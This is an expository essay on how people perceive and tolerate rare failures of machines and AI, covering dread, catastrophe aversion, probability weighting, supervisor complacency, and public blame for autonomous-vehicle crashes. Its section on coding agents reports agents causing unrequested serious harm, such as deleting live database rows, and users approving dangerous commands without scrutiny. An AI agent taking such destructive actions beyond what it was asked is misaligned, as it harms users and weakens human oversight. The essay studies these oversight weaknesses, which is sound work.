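| Motor vehicles | 2.6 | 4.4 | 4.1 | 4.7–7.9 |
| Railroads | 2.5 | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.9–1.1 |

People dreaded flying much more than driving, but they wanted driving, rather than flying, to be several times safer. Ranking the two by expected deaths would give the same priority, since cars kill far more people than airliners do.

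I would not lean on individual figures, though.

The same respondents wanted skiing to be 7 to 12 times safer but smoking hardly any safer, which suggests that a few extreme answers moved the averages. Both studies also analysed average ratings, which can make a group's judgements look more consistent than any one member's.

The list of hazards dates from 1978 and doesn't include AI or self-driving cars, so neither study shows where people would place them. A robotaxi takes control away from its passengers, but so does a train, and railroads aroused no more dread than cars. Gigerenzer (2006), in *Out of the Frying Pan into the Fire*, notes that the person sitting next to the driver of an ordinary car has little control and usually little fear. Lack of control therefore can't fully explain why the students in Liu and colleagues' taxi study felt more fear and dread about the self-driving car.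 Trains are old and familiar, and self-driving cars may come to arouse less dread as people get used to them.

### One accident that kills 100, or 100 that kill one

Ratings of dread combine many features of a hazard. Researchers test whether the number of people killed at once matters in itself by holding expected deaths constant and varying how the deaths are grouped.

Researchers commonly express the result by giving an accident that kills N people a weight of Nᵃ. If a is 1, only the total number of deaths matters. If a is above 1, people are catastrophe averse, meaning they would rather have the deaths spread over many small accidents. If a is below 1, they would rather have the deaths concentrated in a few large accidents. The exponent a corresponds to k in the formula for the tolerated failure rate, c / sᵏ, when severity s is measured in deaths.

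Suppose a city can choose between a fleet of automated vehicles that kills one person every year and a fleet that has a 1% chance each year of an accident that kills 100 people, but otherwise kills nobody. Both have an expected toll of one death a year. The table shows how heavily the large accident counts for different values of a, and how rare that accident would have to be for the city to find the fleets equally bad.

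| a | Weight of one accident that kills 100 | Weight of 100 accidents that kill one | Annual chance that makes the fleets equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.84 | 48 | 100 | 1 in 48 |
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 1 in 100 |
| 1.2 | 251 | 100 | 1 in 251 |
| 2 | 10,000 | 100 | 1 in 10,000 |

Small differences in the exponent *a* have large effects. A city with an exponent of 2 would require the large accident to be 100 times rarer than a city that considered only expected deaths would. Some safety rules use exponents above 1.

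Few experiments find that the public is averse to catastrophe. Rheinberger and Treich list 19 results from studies published between 1981 and 2012. Thirteen point towards a preference for the more catastrophic option, three point towards catastrophe aversion, and three are mixed.

In one of the thirteen studies, Slovic, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff asked several hundred students in 1984 whether they would rather reduce the frequency of accidents that kill one person or of accidents that kill 300. More than 70% chose to reduce the single-death accidents, even though reducing the large accidents would have cut expected deaths by 10%. In a 1995 survey about the London Underground, only 20% of 222 people agreed that 25 to 30 deaths in one accident were worse than the same number in separate accidents, and 23% wanted to spend a safety budget on preventing the large ones. The 0.84 in the table is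 Rheinberger's own estimate, from an experiment in which people traded off the number of road accidents against the deaths in each.

Several of these experiments measure something other than an attitude to catastrophe. In one by Keller and Sarin, 100 islanders needed a scarce serum. Participants could give everyone a low dose, leaving each islander with a 10% chance of dying, or give it all to the 50 northerners, leaving them with a 5% chance and the southerners with 15%. All but one of the 53 participants chose equal doses. This choice counts as catastrophe acceptance because equal doses make the number of deaths more variable, but they raise the standard deviation only from 2.96 deaths to 3.00. Participants were almost certainly thinking about fairness, and they also called equal doses the fairer option.

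Wording can reverse the result. In Tversky and Kahneman's 1981 problem, a disease threatens 600 people, and officials can either save 200 for certain or take a gamble with a one-in-three chance of saving everyone and a two-in-three chance of losing all 600. 72% of respondents chose the certain option when the outcomes were worded as lives saved, but 78% chose the gamble when the same outcomes were worded as deaths.

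The type of hazard seems to matter too. In 2006, Itaoka and colleagues found strong catastrophe aversion when they asked people about nuclear accidents with thousands of deaths. Participants paid attention to how many people an accident would kill but not to how likely it was. Rheinberger and Treich find the contrast with the road experiment unsurprising, because a nuclear accident is rare and beyond an individual's control, while drivers face danger on the road every day and can do something about it. This fits the idea that dread changes how people weigh large accidents, although the two studies also differed in scale and method.

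How the public judges an autonomous system may therefore depend on whether it reminds people more of a car or of a nuclear reactor. Most of the experiments concerned fewer than 1,000 deaths, so they provide little evidence about the most extreme fears.

In *Modeling the Societal Impact of Fatal Accidents*, Slovic, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff argue that no function of the number of deaths adequately describes an accident's effect on society, partly because people treat accidents as signals of future trouble. When a driver falls asleep and kills a pedestrian, we learn little about other drivers. If a robotaxi kills a pedestrian because its software cannot recognize a wheelchair, every car with that software has the same fault. It is therefore reasonable to be more alarmed by the robotaxi accident, even though each accident killed one person.

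### When the probability hardly matters

Catastrophe aversion concerns the weight people give to harm. Strong emotion may also change how they treat probability.

In a 2001 study, the psychologists Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee asked people what they would pay to avoid a hypothetical penalty. For some, the penalty was losing $20. For others, it was a short, painful but harmless electric shock. The typical (median) answers were:

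| Chance of the penalty | To avoid losing $20 | To avoid the shock |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $1 | $7 |
| 99% | $18 | $10 |

People would pay 94% less to avoid losing money when the chance of losing it was 1% rather than 99%, but only 30% less to avoid an electric shock. Rottenstreich and Hsee argue that this is because people react to a vivid outcome by imagining it, and they imagine a shock in much the same way whether the chance is 1% or 99%.

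If people respond to a dreaded machine failure in this way, a developer who makes it 100 times rarer will gain little acceptance. Eliminating the failure, or limiting the harm it can do, might help much more. Such a response would also explain why players in the delivery game seemed to set a fixed limit on severity.

The shock experiment is only indirect evidence for this. People can easily calculate that a 1% chance of losing $20 is worth 20 cents, but there is no similar calculation for a shock. Some of the insensitivity to probability may come from that difficulty rather than from emotion. A 1% chance is also much higher than the failure rates of most deployed machines, and people could behave differently when choosing between risks of one in a million and one in 100 million.

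The studies of catastrophes are also hard to reconcile with insensitivity to probability. Most participants were not especially keen to avoid rare, large accidents, although Rheinberger and Treich point out that people who overreact to small probabilities should be. One explanation is that large death tolls in a questionnaire don't arouse much feeling. A person can vividly imagine one shock, but 300 deaths may feel little different from 200, a diminishing sensitivity that psychologists call "psychophysical numbing".

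### Driving instead of flying after September 2001

Avoiding a dreaded risk can expose people to a larger one. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, many Americans stopped flying. Air passenger miles were 20% lower that October than a year earlier, and still 12% lower in December. Gigerenzer argued in *Dread Risk, September 11, and Fatal Traffic Accidents* (2004) that some of these people drove instead, and that their road deaths over three months outnumbered the passengers killed on the four hijacked planes.

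Gigerenzer's 2006 study extended the period to a year. In the eight months before the attacks, Americans drove 0.9% more than a year earlier. Over the following 12 months the increase was about 3%, and it then fell back to 0.5%. He compared fatal crashes in each month with the average for the same month in 1996–2000, allowing for the slightly higher numbers in early 2001, and estimated that there were 1,505 additional fatal crashes from October 2001 to September 2002. At 1.06 deaths per fatal crash, that is 1,595 deaths, about six times the 256 passengers killed on the planes.

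Other estimates of the effect vary widely. Su, Tran and colleagues, in *Driving under the influence (of stress)*, reanalysed the data behind the 2004 estimate of 353 deaths in three months and found no significant national increase in either miles driven or traffic deaths. They did find a regional effect on driving, and suggested that greater stress made people closer to the attacks drive worse. Blalock, Kadiyali and Simon (2009), in *Driving fatalities after 9/11*, controlled for weather, road conditions and longer trends, and estimated 327 additional deaths a month in late 2001 and perhaps 2,300 in total.

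Judging by mileage, switching from planes to cars probably explains only part of Gigerenzer's total. Driving grew by about two percentage points more than usual. The United States had roughly 36,000 fatal crashes a year, so at average crash rates the extra driving would have caused around 700, less than half of the 1,505. The timing also fits imperfectly, because traffic on rural interstates, where would-be flyers were most likely to drive, rose most in the first three months, but the monthly excess of fatal crashes was higher afterwards. Stress, more dangerous kinds of trips or chance may explain the rest. Gigerenzer acknowledges that this kind of study cannot rule out every other explanation.

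Dread does not always push people towards a greater danger. After bombs on four commuter trains in Madrid killed about 200 people in March 2004, Spaniards took fewer trains for two months, but highway traffic and fatal road accidents did not increase, according to *Avoiding the Death Risk of Avoiding a Dread Risk*. Gigerenzer suggests this was because Spain had less of a car culture, better public transport and long experience of terrorism. Whether avoiding a machine makes people less safe similarly depends on what they do instead. Someone who is afraid of robotaxis loses no safety by taking the train, but may be much less safe driving home tired.

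### How many people fear an AI catastrophe

In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on September 30, 73% of American adults were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, including 38% who were very concerned. A quarter were not so concerned or not concerned at all.

A Politico poll of more than 2,000 adults that month asked about likelihood instead. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reports that about two-thirds saw at least a "moderate" chance that advanced AI could destroy humanity, and 17% were "almost certain". The risk was very small or none for 22%. The "almost certain" answers are hard to interpret because of the word "could". Respondents may have meant only that such an outcome is possible.

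Concern about extinction can come from calculating expected deaths, so it is not evidence of dread in the psychologists' sense. A one-in-1,000 chance of killing all eight billion people is an expected loss of eight million lives, or about 200 years of American road deaths. Someone who believes the chance is that high and cares only about expected deaths has good reason to be very concerned. To separate calculation from dread, a pollster would have to ask people how likely they think extinction is and whether they would be less concerned if the probability were ten or 100 times lower.

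When Quinnipiac asked which worried them more, 52% of respondents chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents. A lower failure rate would not reassure the 52%, because an agent that reliably does what a criminal wants has not failed in the ordinary sense.

Both polls were about future or advanced AI, so they can't show whether the same people would let an agent book their flights today. They are better evidence of public support for limits on AI development. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86% of respondents favoured making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. Given four options for the pace of development, 30% wanted companies to stop building powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47% wanted them to slow down.

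### Whether dread is a mistake

Researchers disagree about how governments should respond to such fears. Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar, argued in a 2002 article that strong emotion leads to "probability neglect", in which people concentrate on a terrible outcome and forget how unlikely it is. A government that simply followed these fears would spend money on vivid dangers when the same money could save more lives elsewhere. Sunstein thought governments should usually respond with information, but he recognized that fear is itself a harm and sometimes worth reducing. After the 2001 attacks, Gigerenzer similarly advised telling people that driving about 12 miles carries the same risk of death as a nonstop flight.

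Slovic wrote in a 1987 review that laypeople may lack information, but their idea of risk is richer than the experts' and includes legitimate concerns that expert assessments usually omit. A count of expected deaths doesn't show whether the victims agreed to the risk, whether they could have protected themselves, or whether somebody else received the benefits. A pedestrian killed by a robotaxi adds as much to the count as a passenger killed after choosing to ride in it.

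The two positions are largely compatible, because dread involves both factual beliefs and ethical objections. Better information should change people's estimates of whether a reactor accident would kill 3,000 people or 100,000. But someone who knows the exact probability of harm can still object to a company exposing pedestrians to a small risk without asking them. Surveys of dread mix these beliefs and objections, but researchers could start to separate them by giving people credible figures, checking that they believe the figures, and measuring how much of their objection remains.

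The main disagreement is over preferences that persist once people know the risks. Someone who values consent or control may still choose a more dangerous option, such as driving instead of flying. Slovic's argument implies that public decisions should give that preference some weight. The case against doing so is strongest when the preference harms other people, for example if a city bans a safer fleet because its residents dread it and more pedestrians die as a result.

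Sunstein thinks that risks should not be ranked by expected deaths alone. In a 2007 thought experiment that Rheinberger and Treich quote, a government faces three environmental problems: a one-in-a-million chance that 200 million people will die, a 50% chance that 400 will die, and the certainty that 200 will. All three have an expected toll of 200. Sunstein would give priority to the first, because losing two-thirds of the American population would be much more than a million times as bad as losing 200 people. He worries that the public would dread it too little and put it last, since people often ignore remote dangers that they have never experienced.

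## Why users come to ignore rare failures

Whether people ignore a rare danger or dread it may depend partly on how they learn about it. Sunstein worried that people ignore remote dangers they have never experienced, yet many people dread reactor accidents without having lived through one. Someone who reads that a machine fails once in 1,000 uses will probably give that failure too much weight, while someone who has used the machine 500 times without trouble will probably give it too little. Voters and potential customers mostly read about failures, whereas the people who supervise a machine learn mostly by using it.

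### How a stated probability gains weight

Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, proposed this formula for the decision weight that takes the place of a loss's probability in prospect theory:

w(p) = p^δ / [p^δ + (1 − p)^δ]^(1/δ)

The stated probability is p, and δ controls how far the weight departs from it. When δ = 1, the weight equals the probability, as it does in an expected-loss calculation. In three one-hour sessions, 25 graduate students chose between gambles and certain amounts of money. The median δ estimated from their choices was 0.69 for losses.

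Suppose a user reads that an AI agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of deleting an important file. The numerator is 0.001^0.69, or 0.0085, and the denominator is 1.011, so the weight is about 0.0084. The user may know that the chance is 1 in 1,000, but chooses as if it were about 1 in 120.

| Stated chance of the loss | Decision weight | Weight ÷ chance |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.45 | 0.9 |
| 5% | 0.11 | 2.2 |
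| 1% | 0.040 | 4.0 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.0084 | 8.4 |
| 1 in a million | 0.000072 | 72 |

For very small probabilities, the formula is approximately p^0.69, so making a failure ten times rarer reduces its weight by a factor of only about five.

The formula also predicts how much rarer a more severe failure has to be to be tolerated. Tversky and Kahneman found that a loss of size s feels bad in proportion to s^0.88. If people tolerate a fixed product of weight and felt loss, the exponent k in the tolerated rate c / sᵏ is 0.88 / 0.69, or about 1.3. A failure ten times as harmful would then have to be about 19 times rarer. The Korean and Chinese surveys instead gave a k below 1, but that result depended on the dollar value of a death.

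The bottom two rows of the table are extrapolations. Tversky and Kahneman endorsed the formula only for probabilities between 5% and 95%, and the smallest chance they asked about was 1%. The students overweighted losses at 1%, but by different amounts for different losses. The median student treated a 1% chance of losing $400 as equivalent to losing $14 for certain, 3.5 times the expected loss, but a 1% chance of losing $200 as equivalent to losing $3, only 1.5 times the expected loss. At one in a million, some people may greatly overweight a failure while others treat its probability as zero.

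### Learning about a risk by taking it

Parents who look up the vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough can read that it causes a high fever in up to one child in 1,000 and a seizure in about one in 14,000. Doctors know these figures too, but they have also vaccinated many children and seldom seen either reaction. Hertwig, Barron and colleagues use this example in *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (2004) to suggest that doctors and parents may disagree about a vaccine even when they have the same statistics.

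In their experiment, 100 Israeli students made choices between two options. Half read the possible payments and their probabilities. The others saw two buttons on a screen and could press each as often as they liked to see what it paid, before making a single choice for real money.

In one problem, students chose between a certain loss of 3 points and a 10% chance of losing 32. This is much like deciding whether to spend a little time checking a machine's work or to let it run. The gamble was chosen by 36% of the students who read the odds and 72% of those who had pressed buttons to learn the outcomes.

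Each of these groups had only 25 students, but later work supports the direction of the result. *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap* (Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig, 2018) combined data from more than 6,000 people and 70,000 choices. Learning from experience made people an average of 9.7 percentage points less likely to choose as a strong concern with the rare outcome would predict. The gap was about 20 points when one option was certain, as in the choice between a definite loss and a gamble, and in such choices it widened as the rare outcome became rarer.

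People in these experiments could sample the options without consequence before making a single choice, whereas users of a machine learn about it from tasks that already matter. Wulff and colleagues made a preliminary comparison with experiments in which every button press counted, and found a gap of similar size when one option was certain.

### Small samples

Most people in these experiments gathered too little evidence to learn much about a rare outcome. The students in Hertwig and colleagues' study pressed the two buttons a median of 15 times in total, and 78% of them saw the rare outcome less often than its probability implied. In the problem with the 32-point loss, 12 of the 25 students saw the loss less often than expected, and all 12 gambled. Only six of the other 13 (46%) gambled, not far above the 36% among students who had read the odds.

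Users of a reliable machine may not have seen it fail even after hundreds of uses. If a machine fails on average once in 1,000 uses and its failures are independent, the chance of seeing no failure in n uses is 0.999ⁿ. After 500 uses, about 61% of users will not have seen a failure.

| Uses so far | No failure seen, if the machine fails 1 in 1,000 times | No failure seen, if it fails 1 in 10,000 times |
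|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90% | 99% |
| 500 | 61% | 95% |
| 1,000 | 37% | 90% |
| 3,000 | 5% | 74% |

The other 39% have seen at least one failure in 500 uses, so their own records suggest a failure rate at least twice the true one. These errors cancel out on average, but most users' records still make the machine look more reliable than it is. People who see a failure early may also stop using the machine, which would leave an even larger share of the remaining users with no failures on record.

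A clean record is evidence of reliability. Someone who has used a machine 500 times without a failure can be fairly sure that it fails less often than one time in 50. But a machine that fails one time in 200 could also produce that record, and that rate is far too high if a failure means a wiped database.

### Recent experience

People may also give too much weight to recent experiences. In Hertwig and colleagues' experiment, the average payments from the second half of a student's button presses correctly predicted 75% of final choices, compared with 59% for the first half. A rare outcome is unlikely to be among someone's most recent experiences, so people who rely on those will tend to overlook it.

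If this applies to machines, long experience won't necessarily help. A user might have given a machine 10,000 tasks and seen it fail ten times, but judge it by only the last 100 tasks. At any given moment, there is about a 90% chance that those 100 tasks include no failure.

However, Wulff and colleagues found this effect only when people decided for themselves when to stop looking, not when the experimenter set the number of draws. If people were forgetting earlier outcomes, the effect should have been at least as strong in the experiments with a set number, which usually had more draws to remember. People may instead stop once they see something that settles the question, which would make their last few draws agree with their choice. Somebody who works with a machine every day doesn't stop collecting evidence in this way, so they may not show the effect.

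### What is left over

*Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions* (Barron and Ursino, 2013) reports a 2006 objection by Fox and Hadar that small samples could explain the whole gap. On this view, people who have never seen a rare loss have little reason to worry about it, and explaining their behavior requires no new theory of choice.

Ungemach and colleagues tested this objection in 2009 by fixing the number of draws and showing people samples that matched the true odds exactly. In two experiments, the gap between these people and those who had read the odds was still 19 and 23 percentage points, according to Wulff and colleagues. Recency is also an unlikely cause, since it generally doesn't appear when the experimenter fixes the number of draws. Wulff and colleagues also found a gap in 3,681 choices where people happened to have seen nearly the right frequencies.

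It is harder to say whether people in this position *underweight* rare outcomes. They might give a rare loss less weight than its probability deserves, or they might just overweight it less than readers do. Of the 32 analyses that Wulff and colleagues reviewed, 12 found underweighting, 14 found overweighting, and the other six fell somewhere in between or were inconclusive. People might not use probabilities at all. Someone who averages what each option has paid so far and picks the higher average would make many of the same choices.

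For most machine failures, this dispute matters less than sample size. Experiments on rare outcomes typically use probabilities between a few percent and 20%, so participants can see the outcome several times and judge how much weight to give it. If a system fails once in 10,000 uses, about three-quarters of users will have seen no failure after 3,000 uses, so they have no experience of failure to weigh.

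Being memorable may only partly make up for a severe failure's rarity. *Rare and extreme outcomes in risky choice* reports an experiment in which people underweighted rare outcomes less when those outcomes were also extreme, but rarity had a considerably larger effect than extremeness. A memorable failure also affects only those who saw it or heard about it. The losses in such experiments are tiny (32 points in Hertwig and colleagues' study came to 64 cents), so the experiments can't show how long someone remembers an injury.

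### Watching for a failure that seldom comes

Many autonomous systems have a human supervisor who is supposed to step in when something goes wrong. If the system is reliable, that person spends hours watching for problems that don't occur. As a result, people monitor or check the automation less than they should, which human-factors researchers call "complacency".

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) provided the first experimental evidence that complacency harms performance. People overlooked failures of an automated monitoring system when they also had other tasks to do, but detected them very efficiently when watching the system was their only task, however reliable it was. Complacency in this sense is partly a decision to direct limited attention away from a task that the automation seems to be handling.

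According to the review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, both novices and experts become complacent, and simple practice doesn't prevent it. The review reaches a similar conclusion about automation bias, which includes following a machine's wrong advice and failing to act because the machine raised no alarm.

Seeing the machine fail may work better than practice. In *Misuse of automation* (2010), Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey trained 88 engineering students to run a simulated spacecraft life-support system. Whenever something broke, an automated aid proposed a diagnosis, which the students could check against the system's readings before accepting. The researchers warned them that the aid was imperfect and told them to check every diagnosis. After either five or 20 correct diagnoses, the aid gave a wrong one. Half of the students had already seen it make a mistake at the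 start of the session.

| Correct diagnoses before the final wrong one | Followed the wrong diagnosis, no earlier mistake seen | Followed the wrong diagnosis, one earlier mistake seen |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 of 22 | 0 of 22 |
| 20 | 3 of 22 | 2 of 22 |
| Both groups | 20.4% | 4.5% |

One early mistake made students much less likely to accept a wrong diagnosis later. Their reported trust recovered after about 20 correct diagnoses, but they kept checking almost everything. The comparison rests on nine students against two, so the size of the effect is very uncertain.

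Supervisors of a more reliable machine see fewer mistakes to learn from. Suppose an improvement makes a machine fail a tenth as often, but its supervisors, who no longer see it fail, miss 20.4% of its failures instead of 4.5%. The number of failures they miss then falls by a factor of 2.2 rather than ten. The improvement is still worth having, but anyone who assumes that the supervisors will stay as alert as before will greatly overestimate its benefit.

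### Objections to complacency as an explanation

In Reichenbach and colleagues' study, students who had seen 20 correct diagnoses made slightly fewer errors than those who had seen five. This result does not support the idea that supervisors relax a little more with each success, although 20 successes over two hours may be too few to reveal a slow decline in vigilance.

Five of the 11 students who accepted the wrong diagnosis had opened every reading they needed to spot the mistake. Four of the five couldn't correctly recall what they had seen. Three of them said that the nitrogen flow was normal when it was much too low. Reichenbach and colleagues call this "looking-but-not-seeing". It is a problem for any employer who relies on records of whether staff carried out their checks, because these students' records would have shown every necessary check as done.

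A supervisor who misses a failure may still have been checking often enough. Suppose that checking a task takes 50 cents of the supervisor's time, and that one task in 1,000 fails at a cost of $100. Checking all 1,000 tasks would cost $500 and save $100 at most, so a supervisor who rarely checks is making a sensible decision. If the failure cost $10,000, the same behaviour would be reckless. Whether a supervisor is complacent therefore depends on how much a failure costs. Supervisors usually know the cost of a check, but they may have only a vague idea of the cost of the worst failure if they have never seen it.

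### How people supervise coding agents

Everyday use of AI agents now provides similar evidence. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), from the AI company Anthropic, describes how people use its coding agent, Claude Code. By default, the agent asked for permission before each action, but users could switch on automatic approval. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%.

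Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people who had used it around ten times. A turn is a stretch of work from when the agent starts to when it stops, typically about 45 seconds. Anthropic takes this as a sign that experienced users have moved from approving every step to watching and stepping in when necessary. But The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* says that experienced users don't intervene much more often.

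The reasons for the interruptions matter more than their number. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, users most often stepped in to give the agent missing technical information or correct it (32%), and next most often because it was slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Other users stopped it because they already had enough help or wanted to do the next step themselves. These users were paying attention, but mostly to whether the work was going well. The figures don't show whether they would have noticed a command that was about to destroy something.

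Some of the growing reliance is probably justified. Between August and December 2025, the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks set by Anthropic's staff doubled, while human interventions fell from an average of 5.4 to 3.3 per session. Programmers can also test code, so they catch many of the agent's mistakes. Anthropic notes that trust may develop more slowly in law, medicine or finance, where checking an answer can take nearly as much expertise as producing it.

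But a user can't learn much about a very rare failure from 750 sessions. If the agent did something disastrous in one session out of 10,000, 93% of people with 750 sessions would never have seen it. Their use of automatic approval would probably rise in the same way if the agent never did this. Users can therefore become justifiably confident about common errors and, without noticing, extend that confidence to rare ones.

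The rise might not mean that individual users became more trusting. The figures cover only people who signed up after September 19, 2025, and Anthropic published them the following February. Anyone who had reached 750 sessions by then was averaging about five a day or more. Such heavy users may have been more willing from the beginning to let the agent run. Some may have taken a while to find the setting. On interruptions, Anthropic points out that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more human input.

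### Approving almost everything

Users who keep manual approval switched on approve 97% of permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Sixty-two percent of users have at some point turned off permission checks or told the agent to stop asking before running shell commands, which can change or delete almost anything on a computer.

An approval rate of 97% doesn't prove that users aren't reading the requests, since that rate would be right if 97% of them were harmless. Users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes before starting work, so they are willing to refuse when they have an opinion. But forming an opinion about a plan is easier than forming one about a routine command that follows dozens of others.

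Anthropic tested whether people would notice a dangerous request by hiring 1,053 professional testers through a research company to do coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

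An automatic check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, so they were not especially hard to recognize. Anthropic was using the comparison to promote that check, so there is reason for caution about how it chose the commands. The testers also had no projects of their own to lose, so they may have been more careless than they would be at work. The drop from 17% to 5% could mean that they grew tired or fell into a habit, but the testers who got through 50 requests may also have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start.

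Rarity itself could be one reason users miss failures. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner reported in 2005 that people searching images often overlook a target if it seldom appears. Anthropic's experiment can't show how much rarity contributed, since every tester saw only one dangerous command. An experiment could test this by planting one dangerous command in some sessions and ten in others.

Severe failures occur in real use. In May and June 2026, Anthropic examined sessions that its safety systems had flagged and looked for serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleted rows in a live database. It found such harm in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in "auto mode", where an automatic check, rather than the user, reviews each action. These percentages are not the agent's overall failure rates because they don't show how many sessions went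 unflagged. Users also chose which mode to use and may have kept manual approval for their riskiest work. Even so, manual approval clearly did not always prevent serious harm.

Since August 14, 2026, new Claude Code sessions on most of Anthropic's individual and team plans have started in auto mode unless the user or an administrator had chosen another setting. Future usage figures will be weaker evidence of trust, because people who let the agent run without asking permission no longer have to choose that setting and may never have thought about it.

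## What one severe accident does to acceptance

Users of a reliable machine may go years without seeing its worst failure. If it then kills someone, millions of people who have never used it hear about the death the same day. News reports seldom include how often such machines fail, but people still form opinions about the machine that failed and others like it.

The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant is the standard example. In *The Social Amplification of Risk*, Kasperson, Renn and colleagues (1988) thought its radiation was unlikely to kill anyone. Yet the accident devastated the utility that owned the plant, led to stricter regulation, reduced reactor operation worldwide and strengthened opposition to nuclear power. A calculation of expected loss that counted only deaths, injuries and damaged equipment would have left out most of these effects.

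### How alarm spreads

Kasperson and colleagues wanted to explain why some minor accidents cause an uproar while people hardly notice serious hazards such as indoor radon. In their framework, news of an accident passes through "amplification stations", which include scientists, journalists, public agencies, campaigners and friends. Each station leaves out some details, stresses others and adds an interpretation.

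Heavy coverage, public disagreement among experts, a dramatic story, and vivid language all tend to increase alarm. The Three Mile Island story was dramatic: one report warned that a hydrogen bubble inside the reactor could explode within two days and blow the reactor's head off.

The framework also includes, under the name "signal value", Slovic's point that people treat accidents as signals of future trouble. A train wreck can kill many people without much effect beyond the victims' families and friends, because trains are familiar and people think they know what went wrong. A small accident at a reactor or a genetics laboratory may cause far more concern if people take it to mean that nobody understands or controls the danger.

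The reaction then has its own effects, which spread from the victims to the company, the industry and sometimes other technologies. When Switzerland destroyed 200 tons of contaminated Vacherin Mont d'Or cheese, rival French producers were pleased at first, but then worldwide consumption of the cheese, including theirs, fell by more than 25%. The reaction can also increase the physical danger. After Three Mile Island, operators shut down and restarted reactors more often for safety checks, although shutting down and restarting are the riskiest stages of running a reactor.

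### What would count against the framework

Almost any public reaction fits this account, because alarm counts as society amplifying the risk and a lack of alarm counts as society attenuating it. Kasperson and colleagues called their work a "fledgling conceptual framework" and left open whether a theory built on it could predict how the public responds to a new risk.

It is also unclear what gets amplified. The word suggests a true level of risk that the public exaggerates, but Kasperson and colleagues deny that there is a "true" risk separate from a socially distorted one. One question, raised in an essay from the James Hutton Institute, a Scottish research centre, is whether the risk becomes louder or actually greater. According to Sceptical Scot's *It was like the Titanic* (2019), the sociologist Arie Rip was the first to point out this kind of problem.

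The framework's separate claims are easier to test. If people who read ten reports of a crash were no more worried than people who read one report with the same facts, the amount of coverage would not matter in itself. If a bus crash and a robotaxi crash with the same death toll and the same coverage left people equally worried about the next one, that would be evidence against the idea of signal value. If concern regularly rose before coverage did, journalists would be responding to public concern rather than causing it.

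Jagiello and Hills (2018) describe a 2015 experiment by Moussaïd and colleagues in which people amplified the risk as they passed a message about a controversial topic along a chain. This supports one part of the framework, that retelling can amplify risk even without journalists. The experiment can't show how much of the reaction to a real accident comes from retelling rather than from the accident itself.

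### The same crash with a different driver

Real accidents differ in too many ways to show whether people react more strongly because a machine was involved. In *Machines versus humans* (2019), Liu, Du and Xu therefore described the same crashes to different people and changed only whether a human or a machine was driving. Across five experiments with 1,267 participants, people judged a crash more severe if it involved a self-driving car. This was true for both injuries and deaths, and even when someone else had caused the crash.

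Liu, Du and Xu think people already have bad feelings about self-driving cars, which make a crash more upsetting and so make people judge it to be worse. If so, the severity *s* in the formula for a tolerated failure rate, c / sᵏ, depends on more than the damage. A death can count for more when a machine was driving, which may be one reason people ask for self-driving cars to be four to five times as safe as human drivers.

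Later experiments measured blame. *Road Rage Against the Machine* (Chu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed a study by Liu and Du in which 325 Chinese participants read about a semi-automated car that killed a pedestrian. Participants blamed the automated system and its manufacturer slightly more than the human driver (7.9 against 7.4 on a ten-point scale). But the two stories described different kinds of mistake. In one the system had a "malfunction", and in the other the human was inattentive, as Zhang, Wallbridge and colleagues (2023) point out in *Public perception of autonomous vehicle capability determines judgment of blame and trust*.

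Chu and colleagues avoided this problem by giving 259 people in China a new story. A car suddenly changes lanes, and a delivery vehicle swerves to avoid it, loses control and kills a pedestrian. Participants blamed the machine and its manufacturer much more than the human driver (6.7 against 5.2), although another vehicle had set off the crash. The machine's crash did not make them feel worse than the human driver's (7.4 for both), so bad feelings can't explain the difference here. Some of it may come from the question, which asked about the machine together with its manufacturer but about the human driver alone. A manufacturer is easier to blame than a driver who had a second to react, because it had years to prepare.

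People also seem to forgive a machine for lacking human foresight, but not for failing at something they expect machines to do well. Zhang and colleagues showed 206 British participants six incidents, each with three outcomes that ranged from a near miss to a crash with injuries. In five of the six, participants blamed the autonomous vehicle more than a human driver and trusted it less. In the sixth, which involved a bus, they blamed the human much more. In a follow-up experiment, the researchers traced this difference to how easily a human driver could have seen the accident coming.

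*Judging Autonomous Vehicles*, by Rachlinski and Wistrich, found that 967 American trial judges were also biased against self-driving vehicles, despite their professional experience. In an older experiment, reported in *From Trolley to Autonomous Vehicle* (2016), 120 American adults instead assigned less responsibility to a self-driving car at fault than to a human driver at fault. Few Americans had encountered a self-driving car by then, and people's expectations of them may have risen since.

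### When the human and the machine both make mistakes

Many cars divide the driving between a person and a machine, so both can fail at once. *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2018) studied how people assign blame when this happens. Its main result became the title of the version published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2020: *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*.

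Each car in these experiments had a main driver and a second driver who could take over, and either could be a person or a machine. In one kind of story, the main driver was steering safely until the second driver took over and hit a pedestrian, so only the second driver made a mistake. Participants blamed that driver about equally whether it was a person (53 points) or a machine (50 points).

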